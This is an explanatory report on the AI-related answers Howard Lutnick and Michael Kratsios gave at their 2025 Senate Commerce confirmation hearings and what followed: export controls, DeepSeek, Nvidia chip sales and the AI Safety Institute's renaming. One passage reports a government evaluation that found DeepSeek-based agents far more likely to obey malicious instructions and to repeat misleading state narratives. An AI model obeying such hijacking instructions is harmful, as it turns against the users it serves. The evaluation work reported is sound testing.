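# What Howard Lutnick and Michael Kratsios told the Senate Commerce Committee about AI in their 2025 confirmation hearings

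## The two hearings and the state of US AI policy in early 2025

The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (the Senate Commerce Committee) examines many presidential nominees to posts that shape American policy on artificial intelligence (AI). It held hearings for two of them in the first weeks of Donald Trump's second term. Howard Lutnick, a Wall Street executive nominated for Secretary of Commerce, appeared on 29 January 2025. Michael Kratsios, a technology official from Trump's first term nominated to direct the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), appeared on 25 February. Senators asked both men about AI, but also about many other subjects, especially at Lutnick's hearing.

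### How the Senate confirms a nominee

Under the US Constitution, a president needs the Senate's consent to fill senior posts. A nominee first files a biography and financial disclosures with the committee that oversees the post, then answers questions at a public hearing. The committee's chairman, its ranking member (the senior senator from the minority party) and the nominee give opening statements. Each senator then usually gets about five minutes, including the nominee's answers. Few senators get past two subjects in that time, and a long, vague answer can use up most of it.

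After the hearing, senators may send the nominee written questions, formally called questions for the record, and the committee prints the replies with the transcript. The official record of Lutnick's hearing, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Nomination of Howard Lutnick, Nominee to Be Secretary, U.S. Department of Commerce* (2025), has nearly 50 pages of written answers to 19 senators. Two of the 19, Shelley Moore Capito and John Fetterman, are not on its list of senators present. The committee's record for Kratsios, *Nomination of Michael Kratsios, Nominee to Be Director* (2025), has about 16 pages of answers to 12 senators.

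The committee then votes on whether to send the nomination to the full Senate, which usually votes twice, once to end debate and once to confirm. Each vote requires a simple majority. No law holds an official to what he said as a nominee. Senators can only quote his words back to him and use budgets, later hearings and other nominations as leverage.

Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired both hearings. Maria Cantwell of Washington was the ranking Democrat. Republicans held 15 of the committee's seats and Democrats 13.

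### What each office controls, and who the nominees were

In early 2025, the Commerce Department had most of the federal government's practical tools for influencing AI. One of its agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), develops measurements and publishes standard methods that companies may choose to follow, but it does not regulate anyone. In January 2023, NIST published a framework for managing the risks of AI systems, as Congress had required by law. From late 2023, it also housed the AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced models and wrote guidance on their risks.

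The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has much stronger powers than NIST, which does not penalise companies for ignoring its guidance. BIS writes and enforces export controls, the rules that forbid selling certain goods abroad or require a licence to do so. For AI, those goods are mainly advanced chips, and a company that ships a controlled chip without a licence can face fines and prosecution. Cantwell placed BIS at the "top of the list" of Lutnick's duties in her opening statement. The department was also handing out grants under the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chip factories in the United States.

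All this is a small part of the Secretary's job. Bloomberg Government's *Howard Lutnick, Cantor CEO, Confirmed by Senate to Lead Commerce* (2025) describes the department's responsibilities as running "from fisheries management to export controls". Cantwell told Lutnick that the weather and oceans agency accounts for 60 percent of the department's budget. She also recalled that an earlier Secretary, Ron Brown, listed his responsibilities for trade and technology and then admitted that any member of Congress who phoned him was calling about fish.

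Congress created OSTP in 1976 to advise the president on science and technology and to coordinate policy across agencies. It grants no licences and cannot issue rules that bind companies, so its director's influence depends on whether the president listens and other agencies cooperate. Axios' *Michael Kratsios confirmed to lead OSTP* (2025) described Kratsios as likely to be a key adviser to Trump and to work closely with David Sacks, the White House's lead on AI and cryptocurrency. Lutnick could therefore act on a promise about chip exports through regulation, while Kratsios could promise mostly to advise, draft and persuade.

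Lutnick's career was in finance and had little to do with AI policy. He joined the trading firm Cantor Fitzgerald straight after college and became its chairman at 35, as Cruz recounted, and he rebuilt the firm after the attacks of 11 September 2001 killed his brother and 658 of its employees. Cantwell's questions about his past concerned cryptocurrency. She wanted to know how he would behave when writing rules for a market in which he had business interests.

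Kratsios had held a similar job in Trump's first term as US chief technology officer, a post inside OSTP. The Senate approved him for that post by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single objection can stop, according to Next TV's *Senate Confirms New Trump Administration CTO*. He worked on the American AI Initiative, the first Trump administration's AI strategy, and later served as acting under secretary of defence for research and engineering, according to the law firm Akin Gump's account of the hearing, *Kratsios and Meador Confirmation Hearing Focuses on AI, Spectrum and Big Tech* (2025). Between Trump's terms he became a managing director at Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers and tests their models.

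### Biden's order, Trump's order and the AI Safety Institute

Both men stood to inherit a policy that began with Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can cancel it with a signature. Biden's order required developers of very large AI models to report their training runs and safety test results to the Commerce Department. The reporting threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations, more than anyone was known to have used on a model at the time. Biden also gave NIST several assignments, including writing guidance on how to test models for dangerous abilities.

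Two days later, on 1 November 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the AI Safety Institute. Her department set it up inside NIST to carry out the work the order had assigned to NIST, though the order itself does not mention an institute. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release.

Congress had not created the institute either. In 2024, four members of the Commerce Committee, the Democrats Cantwell and John Hickenlooper and the Republicans Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn, sponsored a bill that would have established it in law. The committee approved the bill that July, but Congress never passed it.

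Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This removed the basis for the reporting requirement and for NIST's assignments under the order. The institute survived because it rested on a decision of the Commerce Department, but this also left it with little protection, since the next Secretary could shrink, rename or close it without asking Congress. (Lutnick renamed it in June 2025.) A senator who cared about the institute therefore had good reason to ask the nominee for Secretary what he planned to do with it.

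On 23 January Trump signed a replacement, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". Akin Gump notes that it calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Trump gave three advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan: his assistant for science and technology, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and his national security adviser. Kratsios was to hold the science and technology post alongside the OSTP directorship, so senators in February were questioning someone who would help write the plan. Trump also ordered a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's order, with instructions to suspend or undo whatever conflicted with the new policy. The plan appeared in July 2025, and the White House page *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* lists its three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy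 and security.

### Chips, DeepSeek and the fall in Nvidia's shares

Export controls were in flux as well. In mid-January 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which people soon shortened to the AI diffusion rule. Earlier controls had aimed mainly at China and a few dozen other countries. With the new rule BIS meant to govern where advanced AI chips went across the whole world, and it sorted countries into three groups:

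- The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips with few restrictions.
- China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes remained essentially shut out.
- Everyone else, well over 100 countries including India, Israel and Switzerland, faced national caps on the computing power they could import, with exceptions for small orders and for data-centre operators that met security conditions.

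The rule also covered the weights of the most powerful closed models, which are the numbers a model learns during training. The caps were meant to stop Chinese companies from obtaining chips through third countries or renting them there. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, objected strongly, and critics argued that capped countries would turn to Chinese suppliers. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, which left the decision on whether to keep the rule to the incoming Secretary of Commerce. On 13 May, the department announced that it would drop the rule.

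Cantwell reminded Lutnick that in a memorandum of 20 January, Trump had ordered the Secretary of Commerce to review the export controls with the Secretary of State and recommend changes.

Also on 20 January, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a freely downloadable model that came close to the best American systems at reasoning tasks. The company had put the cost of the final training run for R1's base model at under $6 million, a figure that left out salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of chips. Investors feared that good AI might need far fewer chips than they had assumed. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell about 17 percent, wiping out nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss any US company had suffered.

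Lutnick's hearing was that Wednesday. Cantwell said his responsibility for export controls "just got a lot bigger yesterday", when an announcement from China wiped $600 billion off the value of a leading American company. She was clearly referring to DeepSeek and Nvidia, though she named neither. The drop had actually come on Monday, two days before the hearing.

The episode could be taken to show that export controls had failed, since a Chinese laboratory had nearly caught up in spite of them, or that they were too loose and needed tightening. DeepSeek had reported training R1's underlying model on the H800, a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay just inside the limits BIS set in October 2022. BIS extended the limits to cover the H800 a year later. R1 was weak evidence about how well the tighter rules worked, because Chinese companies had been able to buy H800s legally before those rules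 took effect.

### Between the hearings

Kratsios's hearing came four weeks after Lutnick's, and the mood had changed. In between, on 11 February, Vice President JD Vance, who had introduced Lutnick at his hearing, told other governments at an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. The United States then declined to sign the summit's joint declaration.

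The following week the administration began dismissing staff at science agencies. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's university research, dismissed 168 people on 18 February, about a tenth of its workforce. There was also talk of cutting its budget by up to two-thirds. Press reports that week said NIST was preparing to dismiss roughly 500 recent hires, including people at the AI Safety Institute. Several Democrats questioned Kratsios about the dismissals and possible cuts, according to *Senate Commerce Committee Moves OSTP Director Nomination to Full Senate*, from FABBS, a federation of behavioural-science societies.

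### How much room AI had

Both hearings divided their time between AI and other topics. At Lutnick's, fisheries, broadband and tariffs took up much of the morning. Cruz's office afterwards published a selection of six of his answers, the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI* (2025), and one is about AI. The others cover his reasons for taking the job, radio spectrum, semiconductor factories, broadband subsidies, and tariffs as a way to help farmers and fishermen.

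Kratsios's hearing focused more on technology, but he shared it with Mark Meador, a nominee to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection and antitrust law. Each senator therefore had only a few minutes to question both men. Cruz spent more of his opening statement on the commission's record under Biden than on OSTP. Several members used their time on whether technology companies censor conservatives, a matter for Meador.

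### The votes

The committee approved Lutnick by 16 to 12 on 5 February. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Confirms Howard Lutnick as Commerce Secretary* (2025) called this a party-line vote, which cannot be right because the Republicans had only 15 seats. *Senate confirms Lutnick along party lines* (Quiñones, 2025) reported that the sixteenth vote came from Fetterman, the only Democrat in favour. Cruz then urged the full Senate to follow the committee's "bipartisan support". The Senate confirmed Lutnick by 51 to 45 on 18 February, and no Democrat, including Fetterman, voted for him.

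Kratsios had a much easier time. The committee approved him by 24 to 4 on 12 March, so at least nine of its 13 Democrats must have voted yes. The Senate confirmed him by 74 to 25 on 25 March. According to Communications Daily's *Senate Votes 74-25 to Confirm Kratsios as OSTP Director* (2025), 21 members of the Democratic caucus backed him, including Cantwell. Earlier that day, committee Democrats Lisa Blunt Rochester, Andy Kim, Edward Markey, Gary Peters and Brian Schatz had voted against ending debate on his nomination (Congressional Record, 2025). Only four senators had opposed him in committee, so at least one of these five had changed position.

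Kratsios received 21 Democratic votes and Lutnick received none. Trump had put Lutnick in charge of his tariff agenda, which could by itself account for much of the opposition to him, so the gap doesn't show what Democrats thought of the two men's views on AI.

Both men were still in office in late 2026. On 2 November, Donovan (2026) argued against Kratsios, the OSTP director, in *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?* On 3 December, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) announced that Lutnick would testify voluntarily before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December. His testimony would cover how Nvidia's technology had reached China despite export controls, according to The National's *US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick agrees to testify before Congress on Nvidia* (2026).

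## Lutnick's spoken answers on AI standards, DeepSeek and chip exports

In his spoken answers on AI, Lutnick kept returning to American standards and to tariffs that would back up export controls. He had only a few seconds to decide what mattered in each question, so the answers are good evidence of his instincts. They are weaker evidence of settled policy, because he had not yet seen the department from the inside and because, when Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, asked whether he would cut broadband money on Trump's orders, he kept repeating that he worked for the president. His answers weren't entirely improvised, since more than a dozen senators mentioned earlier conversations with him, many of them in their offices.

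### The same answer to three senators

John Thune of South Dakota, the Republican majority leader, was the first to ask about regulating AI. He wanted Congress to provide "basic accountability for high-risk AI models without onerous regulations". According to the transcript on GovInfo, the government's publishing site, Lutnick replied that the Commerce Department's cybersecurity rules were "the gold standard of the world" and that the department should use the same model for AI. Thune said he favoured a light touch and mentioned his bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Their 2023 bill would have required developers of the riskiest systems to certify that they met federal standards. Lutnick did not say whether he would accept such a requirement.

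Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked what would replace the AI Safety Institute, which he called one of the very few things in AI policy that people were not arguing about. He spoke as though Trump had ended the institute by revoking Biden's order, but it was still operating, and Lutnick did not correct him. Lutnick again offered the cybersecurity model, predicted that standards could win bipartisan agreement, and repeated Thune's phrase about a light enough touch. Schatz said he was not attached to an institute as such, but that it was still "unclear to me what we are doing instead".

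Todd Young, an Indiana Republican who had co-sponsored the bill to establish the institute in law, asked Lutnick to keep supporting NIST's voluntary standards. Lutnick said he was happy to, praised the agency's scientists and proposed "a light-touch model like that in AI". Young added that if the United States harmonised its standards with countries other than China, exporters in those countries would have to meet American expectations on transparency and consumer protection. Nextgov's *Trump's Commerce pick backs light-touch regulation in emerging tech policy* (2025) took its headline from Lutnick's answer.

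Later questions showed how much senators could disagree about what "standards" should include. Ted Cruz, the chairman, said the institute had politicised NIST's work, and asked Lutnick to keep its guidance from becoming "a Trojan horse for social policy". Lutnick said yes. Cruz complained in particular that the institute required climate assessments. NIST's 2024 guidance did list environmental harm and false information among the risks of generative AI, but it was voluntary. Minutes later Maria Cantwell, the ranking Democrat, asked Lutnick to work with her, Young and Cruz on a version of the institute that could pass Congress. He said he would be delighted to work on "standards, not safety", then added that the two "may end up with the exact same concept".

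Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, then asked Lutnick to commit to preventing discriminatory algorithms. "It makes sense," Lutnick said. Markey wanted binding protections, but in the same round of questions Lutnick had also agreed with Cruz, who wanted NIST to stay away from social questions altogether.

### What copying the cybersecurity rules would mean

NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework in 2014 and the current version in February 2024. It is essentially a long list of results that a well-protected organisation should achieve, under six headings: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. One result is an up-to-date inventory of the organisation's hardware. NIST does not prescribe how to achieve these results.

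A company using the framework first lists the results it already achieves, which NIST calls a current profile. It then writes a target profile of the results it wants, compares the two and plans how to close the gap. It can also rate its handling of risk on a four-step scale from "partial" to "adaptive". NIST doesn't inspect anyone or award certificates, but Trump ordered federal agencies to use the framework in 2017, and customers, insurers and regulators often ask companies whether they follow it.

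NIST had already done this with AI two years earlier, in the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023. That framework is also voluntary. It has four headings (govern, map, measure and manage), and companies can use it to write profiles. Most of what Lutnick proposed was therefore existing policy, although he spoke as if the department had not yet tried this with AI.

Lutnick never said who would test advanced models. A company can check its own hardware inventory, but testing whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power company's network takes specialist knowledge, some of it classified, and researchers were still inventing many of the tests. The AI Safety Institute had begun this work. In late 2024, it and its British counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published the results.

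Lutnick's answers did not make clear who would run the tests described in a published standard. He could have meant that the government would keep testing, that private auditors would take over, or that companies would test themselves. Schatz came closest to asking, but ran out of time. Lutnick kept the institute when he renamed it in June 2025, and the new name includes the word "standards".

### DeepSeek and China

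Lutnick was much more forceful about China. When Deb Fischer, a Nebraska Republican, asked how he would handle Chinese threats in technology markets, he said he took "a very jaundiced view of China". He told her that DeepSeek had relied on Meta's open platform and on Nvidia chips that it had bought in bulk after finding ways around export controls. He said China was welcome to compete but had to stop using American tools to do it, and that "when we say no, the answer has got to be no."

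When Young asked about American research leaking to adversaries, Lutnick brought up DeepSeek himself. He said the company had made its model "dirt cheap" with what it had "taken from us, stolen from us, or leveraged from us". Of those three accusations, only theft is clearly a crime.

Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, raised DeepSeek's claim that it had trained its model on older chips that complied with the export rules. Lutnick did not accept this. "They stole things, they broke in, they have taken our IP," he said. He said export controls without tariffs behind them were like "whack-a-mole", because China would find a way around each new restriction. Axios (2025) highlighted that line the same day. He proposed threatening China's trade as a whole, so that it would have more to lose than to gain from evading a control.

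Budd also asked whether Americans were so focused on regulating AI at home that China might be first to reach artificial general intelligence, usually defined as AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Lutnick answered only "Yes." The question was leading, and Congress had passed no general AI regulation that could have slowed anyone down, so the reply mostly shows that he saw China getting there first as the greater danger. Asked what to do about it, he returned to American standards.

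Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, was more careful about DeepSeek, saying it was "possible" that the company had used distillation. In distillation, a developer puts a huge number of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Schmitt hoped the episode would be a Sputnik moment, and that the country would worry less about controlling AI or "woke AI". Lutnick agreed about getting "the nonsense off the chart" but did not address distillation. When John Curtis, a Utah Republican, doubted that DeepSeek's model was so cheap, Lutnick replied that "it is easy to be cheaper if you steal it", and no senator asked him for evidence.

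### How well his claims about DeepSeek hold up

The claim about chips is doubtful. DeepSeek reported training R1's base model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which were legal to buy until October 2023. Nvidia, rather than DeepSeek, had arguably found a way around the first export controls, imposed in 2022, by designing the H800. DeepSeek's parent company, a hedge fund, had bought about 10,000 of the older A100s before those controls. On the day Lutnick testified, DeepSeek could still legally buy another Nvidia chip, the H20.

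DeepSeek may also have evaded export controls. In June 2025 a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large numbers of H100s, which Nvidia was never allowed to sell in China, and that it had tried to get chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. Nvidia said DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, and neither side published proof.

Lutnick was partly right about Meta. DeepSeek built two of the smaller versions of R1 on Meta's Llama models and others on models from the Chinese company Alibaba, but it built the full R1 on its own model. Anyone can download Llama from Meta, so using it wasn't theft, though Lutnick could fairly complain that Meta was helping a competitor.

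No public evidence of a break-in has appeared, and distillation requires only an ordinary customer account. OpenAI said around the time of the hearing that it had signs of DeepSeek distilling its models, which its terms of service forbid. DeepSeek's researchers wrote in *Nature* in September 2025 that they had not done so deliberately, though the web pages in their training data included text from OpenAI's models. Copying cannot be the whole explanation for R1's abilities, because other laboratories soon reproduced parts of the reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek had published for training it to reason.

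On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026). Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. According to Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), one US official said Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The 2026 accusation does not establish how DeepSeek made R1 in 2024, but it fits Schmitt's cautious guess better than Lutnick's claim that the company "broke in".

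### Saying no, and then yes, to chip sales

When Lutnick's department dropped the AI diffusion rule in May 2025, it said the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status, and it promised a simpler replacement. But the rule's caps had targeted the kind of evasion Lutnick had complained about to Fischer and Budd. The objections to the rule were serious, but without it Chinese companies could still get chips through third countries.

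Lutnick's department at first restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had built to fit the October 2023 export limits. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell H20s in China, because buyers might use them in supercomputers. The requirement effectively banned these sales, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that three months later the administration assured Nvidia it could resume shipments.

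Lutnick explained the reversal on CNBC that July. He said the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. In January, by contrast, he had wanted China to stop using American tools. He also linked the decision to a deal over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed from China. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from these sales. Few sales followed, partly because Beijing discouraged companies from buying. The Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had found Lutnick's remarks insulting.

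In September 2025 BIS extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on the list, to stop listed firms from using the common loophole of buying through a subsidiary. China responded with sweeping controls on rare earths. Under the truce that followed, BIS suspended the extension for a year from 10 November. The administration was now giving up export controls to settle a trade dispute, although Lutnick had wanted at the hearing to use trade to strengthen them.

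Allowing H200 sales was a bigger concession, because the chip has more than six times the H20's computing power by the measure BIS uses. Lutnick said in November 2025 that the decision was Trump's, and Trump announced on 8 December that he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 percent. In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption against such licences with case-by-case review. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, buyers must rule out military use, and a company may ship China no more than half the volume it sells at home. The government collects its 25 percent as a tariff when the chips pass through the country for testing. Lutnick had wanted tariffs tied to export controls, but this one applies to approved sales and does nothing to punish evasion.

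Supporters of these sales argue that they keep China dependent on American chips and give it less reason to develop its own. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until he resigned in November 2026, largely persuaded Trump and Lutnick of this, according to *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026). Critics reply that China will build its own chips anyway and meanwhile gets computing power it could not make itself. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS under Lutnick, told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). The policy had therefore done little so far to help China or to make it dependent. Three people told The Information, for *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, that Kessler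 pressed staff to approve sales faster. If they are right, the policy's small effect was not due to a lack of effort at BIS.

### The Megaspeed dispute

The hardest test of Lutnick's promise to Fischer came in 2026, over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that US officials suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Caputo and Curi, citing six unnamed senior sources, only some of whom had heard the discussions firsthand, report that Trump approved action against suspected diversion in May, in August and on 5 November, and that Lutnick and Kessler held back each time. They write that at the November meeting in the Oval Office, Lutnick warned that the controls would "start a trade war with China", and others replied that China was already doing what he feared. After Trump had decided, Lutnick offered to draw up options and come back.

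A Commerce Department spokesperson denied that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confronted Lutnick, but did not immediately comment on the rest of this account. If the sources are right, Lutnick cited the risk of a trade fight in November 2026 as a reason not to impose an export control, reversing his January 2025 argument to Budd that the threat of a trade fight would make such controls work.

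On 23 November, 18 days after the Oval Office meeting, BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. They now need a licence for anything covered by US export rules, and BIS will refuse it by default. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not find that any had taken place.

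At the hearing, Cantwell had put BIS at the top of Lutnick's duties. That November she wrote to him that he had failed to protect national security. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026) quotes her complaint that his department "fails to enforce its own controls". In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) of the conservative American Enterprise Institute accused Washington of knowingly protecting loopholes for China. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, called it "troubling and potentially telling" when Lutnick backed out of a hearing set for 10 December, according to *US Commerce Secy Howard Lutnick will testify on NVIDIA exports* (2026). Lutnick then agreed to a new date.

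Some critics suspect a conflict of interest. Lutnick had promised the Commerce Committee that he would sell all his business interests within 90 days of confirmation. His former firm, Cantor Fitzgerald, held about $1.2 billion of Nvidia stock when Trump nominated him, and he was friendly with Huang, according to CBS News' *Lutnick should have prevented the diversion of sensitive Nvidia AI chips*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Bessent on AI chip curbs*, relays a New York Times report linking the family firm to a Malaysian data centre that may serve the Chinese company Tencent. These ties justify questions, but they do not show why he resisted action against Megaspeed. Bessent, his main opponent in the dispute, also wanted to keep selling to China. He said in November that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, ABC News reported in *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed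 for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

BIS did close one gap that month. Since 19 November it has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Chinese laboratories had been renting chips abroad that they could not import. The diffusion rule, which BIS had dropped 18 months earlier, also targeted such rentals.

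Congress was meanwhile preparing to take some decisions away from the Secretary. On 3 December Scott agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, one of them would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. BIS was still licensing H200 sales case by case.

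## Kratsios's spoken answers on NIST, regulation and research

Ted Cruz repeated to Kratsios the complaint he had made to Lutnick, that Biden-era testing standards were "a Trojan horse for progressive social policies". He said the first Trump administration had wanted NIST to develop basic measurement standards for AI, but Biden's officials had turned to supposed "risks" such as bias and misinformation. He asked how Biden had deviated from the strategy that Kratsios helped write.

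Kratsios replied that a government-wide AI strategy should give each agency work that suits its mission. He said that NIST had a long bipartisan history of doing measurement science and that its AI work should keep to that. He did not use the opportunity to attack Biden.

### What measurement science covers

Measurement science aims to make a number mean the same thing to everyone who uses it. Researchers have to define the quantity, write a procedure that other laboratories can repeat, and estimate the error. NIST, for example, sells peanut butter with certified amounts of fat so that food laboratories can check their instruments. To measure how well an AI model can hack, researchers similarly need to agree on the tasks, set the scoring rules, and estimate how much the score would vary if they repeated the test.

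Testing a model is a different job from deciding how much risk to accept. A laboratory can report that a model completed 40 percent of the hacking tasks in a test, but that figure is not enough to decide whether the company should release the model.

Kratsios's formula allows some of the work Cruz disliked, because bias can also be measured. In December 2019, when Kratsios was US chief technology officer, NIST published tests of 189 face recognition programs. Many wrongly matched photographs of two different people 10 to 100 times as often when the faces were Asian or African American as when they were white. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which Cruz said Biden's officials had misused, lists fairness and bias among the subjects NIST should define, but not misinformation, so Cruz had a better case on misinformation.

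Kratsios gave a fuller answer to Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat and former computer programmer. She was worried that DeepSeek had exposed users' data, and asked how he would ensure that American models met minimum security requirements. He said the government should support the science needed to test models, and called NIST "a great place" to refine it, but he did not propose any requirements. He recalled that Anthropic's chief executive had told the Senate two years earlier that adequate methods for evaluating models did not exist.

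The AI Safety Institute was already developing such tests inside NIST, but nobody named it during the hearing, which lasted more than two hours, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's record. Schatz, who had asked Lutnick what would replace the institute, was not on the list of senators present. The job Kratsios was nominated for would not have given him control of the institute.

### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

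Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that he would turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls the new body "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes his explanation that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards."

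This is hard to reconcile with the institute's record, because its guidance and testing agreements were voluntary and Biden's binding reporting requirement had already ended.

Much of the institute's work survived. CAISI stayed inside NIST and became industry's main contact in the government for testing commercial AI systems, according to NIST (2025). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". He also told it to look for foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems and to oppose burdensome regulation of American technology abroad, which is a diplomatic task that has little to do with measurement. The risks the old institute studied had included threats to individual rights, which were not on the new list.

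In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, argued that it marked a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek that September gives some support to both views. Its staff ran the kind of security tests the institute had been developing, and found that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to obey malicious instructions. They were also still measuring misinformation, but now in a Chinese competitor's products, and found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models.

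### The centre's troubles in 2026

CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the centre's third name. The change reflects the federal government's new terminology. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the government has adopted "super intelligence", which Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence", although some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. The centre's official role is much the same, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still presents it as industry's main contact for testing.

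In practice the centre is weak. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). The head of NIST has been doing the job alongside his own. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften the centre's findings, while others think that being closer to Trump could bring it influence and money.

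The centre has also stopped publishing its test results. In June, Hsiao (2026) relayed an account in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the administration had ordered this, and Congress began asking about it in August. There is a good reason for secrecy when a report would show attackers which model is best at hacking. But outsiders cannot check results they have not seen, and Kratsios had told Rosen that the field lacked reliable methods.

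NIST still publishes work on how to test AI systems. It is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on the centre's draft guidance for measuring "uplift", or how much more a person can do with an AI system than without one. It also has a consortium with six task groups on AI measurement and evaluation. In July 2026 it introduced a platform that grades models on data reserved for the purpose (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Reserving the data matters because a model may have seen a public test's questions during training. This work is close to what Kratsios described to Rosen.

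The White House has been less open about its own plans. It finished a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models in August 2026 but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later withheld key documents about the framework from a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite a September agreement.

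### Four parts of a technology strategy

When Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, asked about training workers, Kratsios said he builds any strategy for an emerging technology from four parts: research, regulation, workforce and international engagement. He described the same four parts to Todd Young and to Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican. They date back to Trump's February 2019 executive order on AI, which Kratsios told Young he would build on.

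He told Moreno that the government should pay for early research that companies have no incentive to do. He said it should also train scientists, prepare other workers to use new technology, and help allies adopt American products while resisting China's. On regulation, he talked about "removing barriers to innovation" and named no AI risk that needed a new rule. Near the end of her time, Tammy Baldwin, a Wisconsin Democrat, asked him what guardrails he wanted for AI in health care. He spoke about drug discovery and better-run hospitals but mentioned no guardrails.

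Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, asked about the public lists of AI uses that Trump had required agencies to compile in 2020. Kratsios supported the lists but wanted them to highlight important uses, so that readers would not have to search through minor ones such as browser assistants. Peters suggested sorting uses by risk, since an autonomous weapon is very different from software that predicts truck repairs. Kratsios preferred "impact", meaning how much a system affects the services an agency provides.

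The White House budget office adopted Kratsios's term in April 2025, when it told agencies to take extra precautions with "high-impact" AI. But it defined the term by a system's effects on people's rights and safety, which is much closer to what Peters meant.

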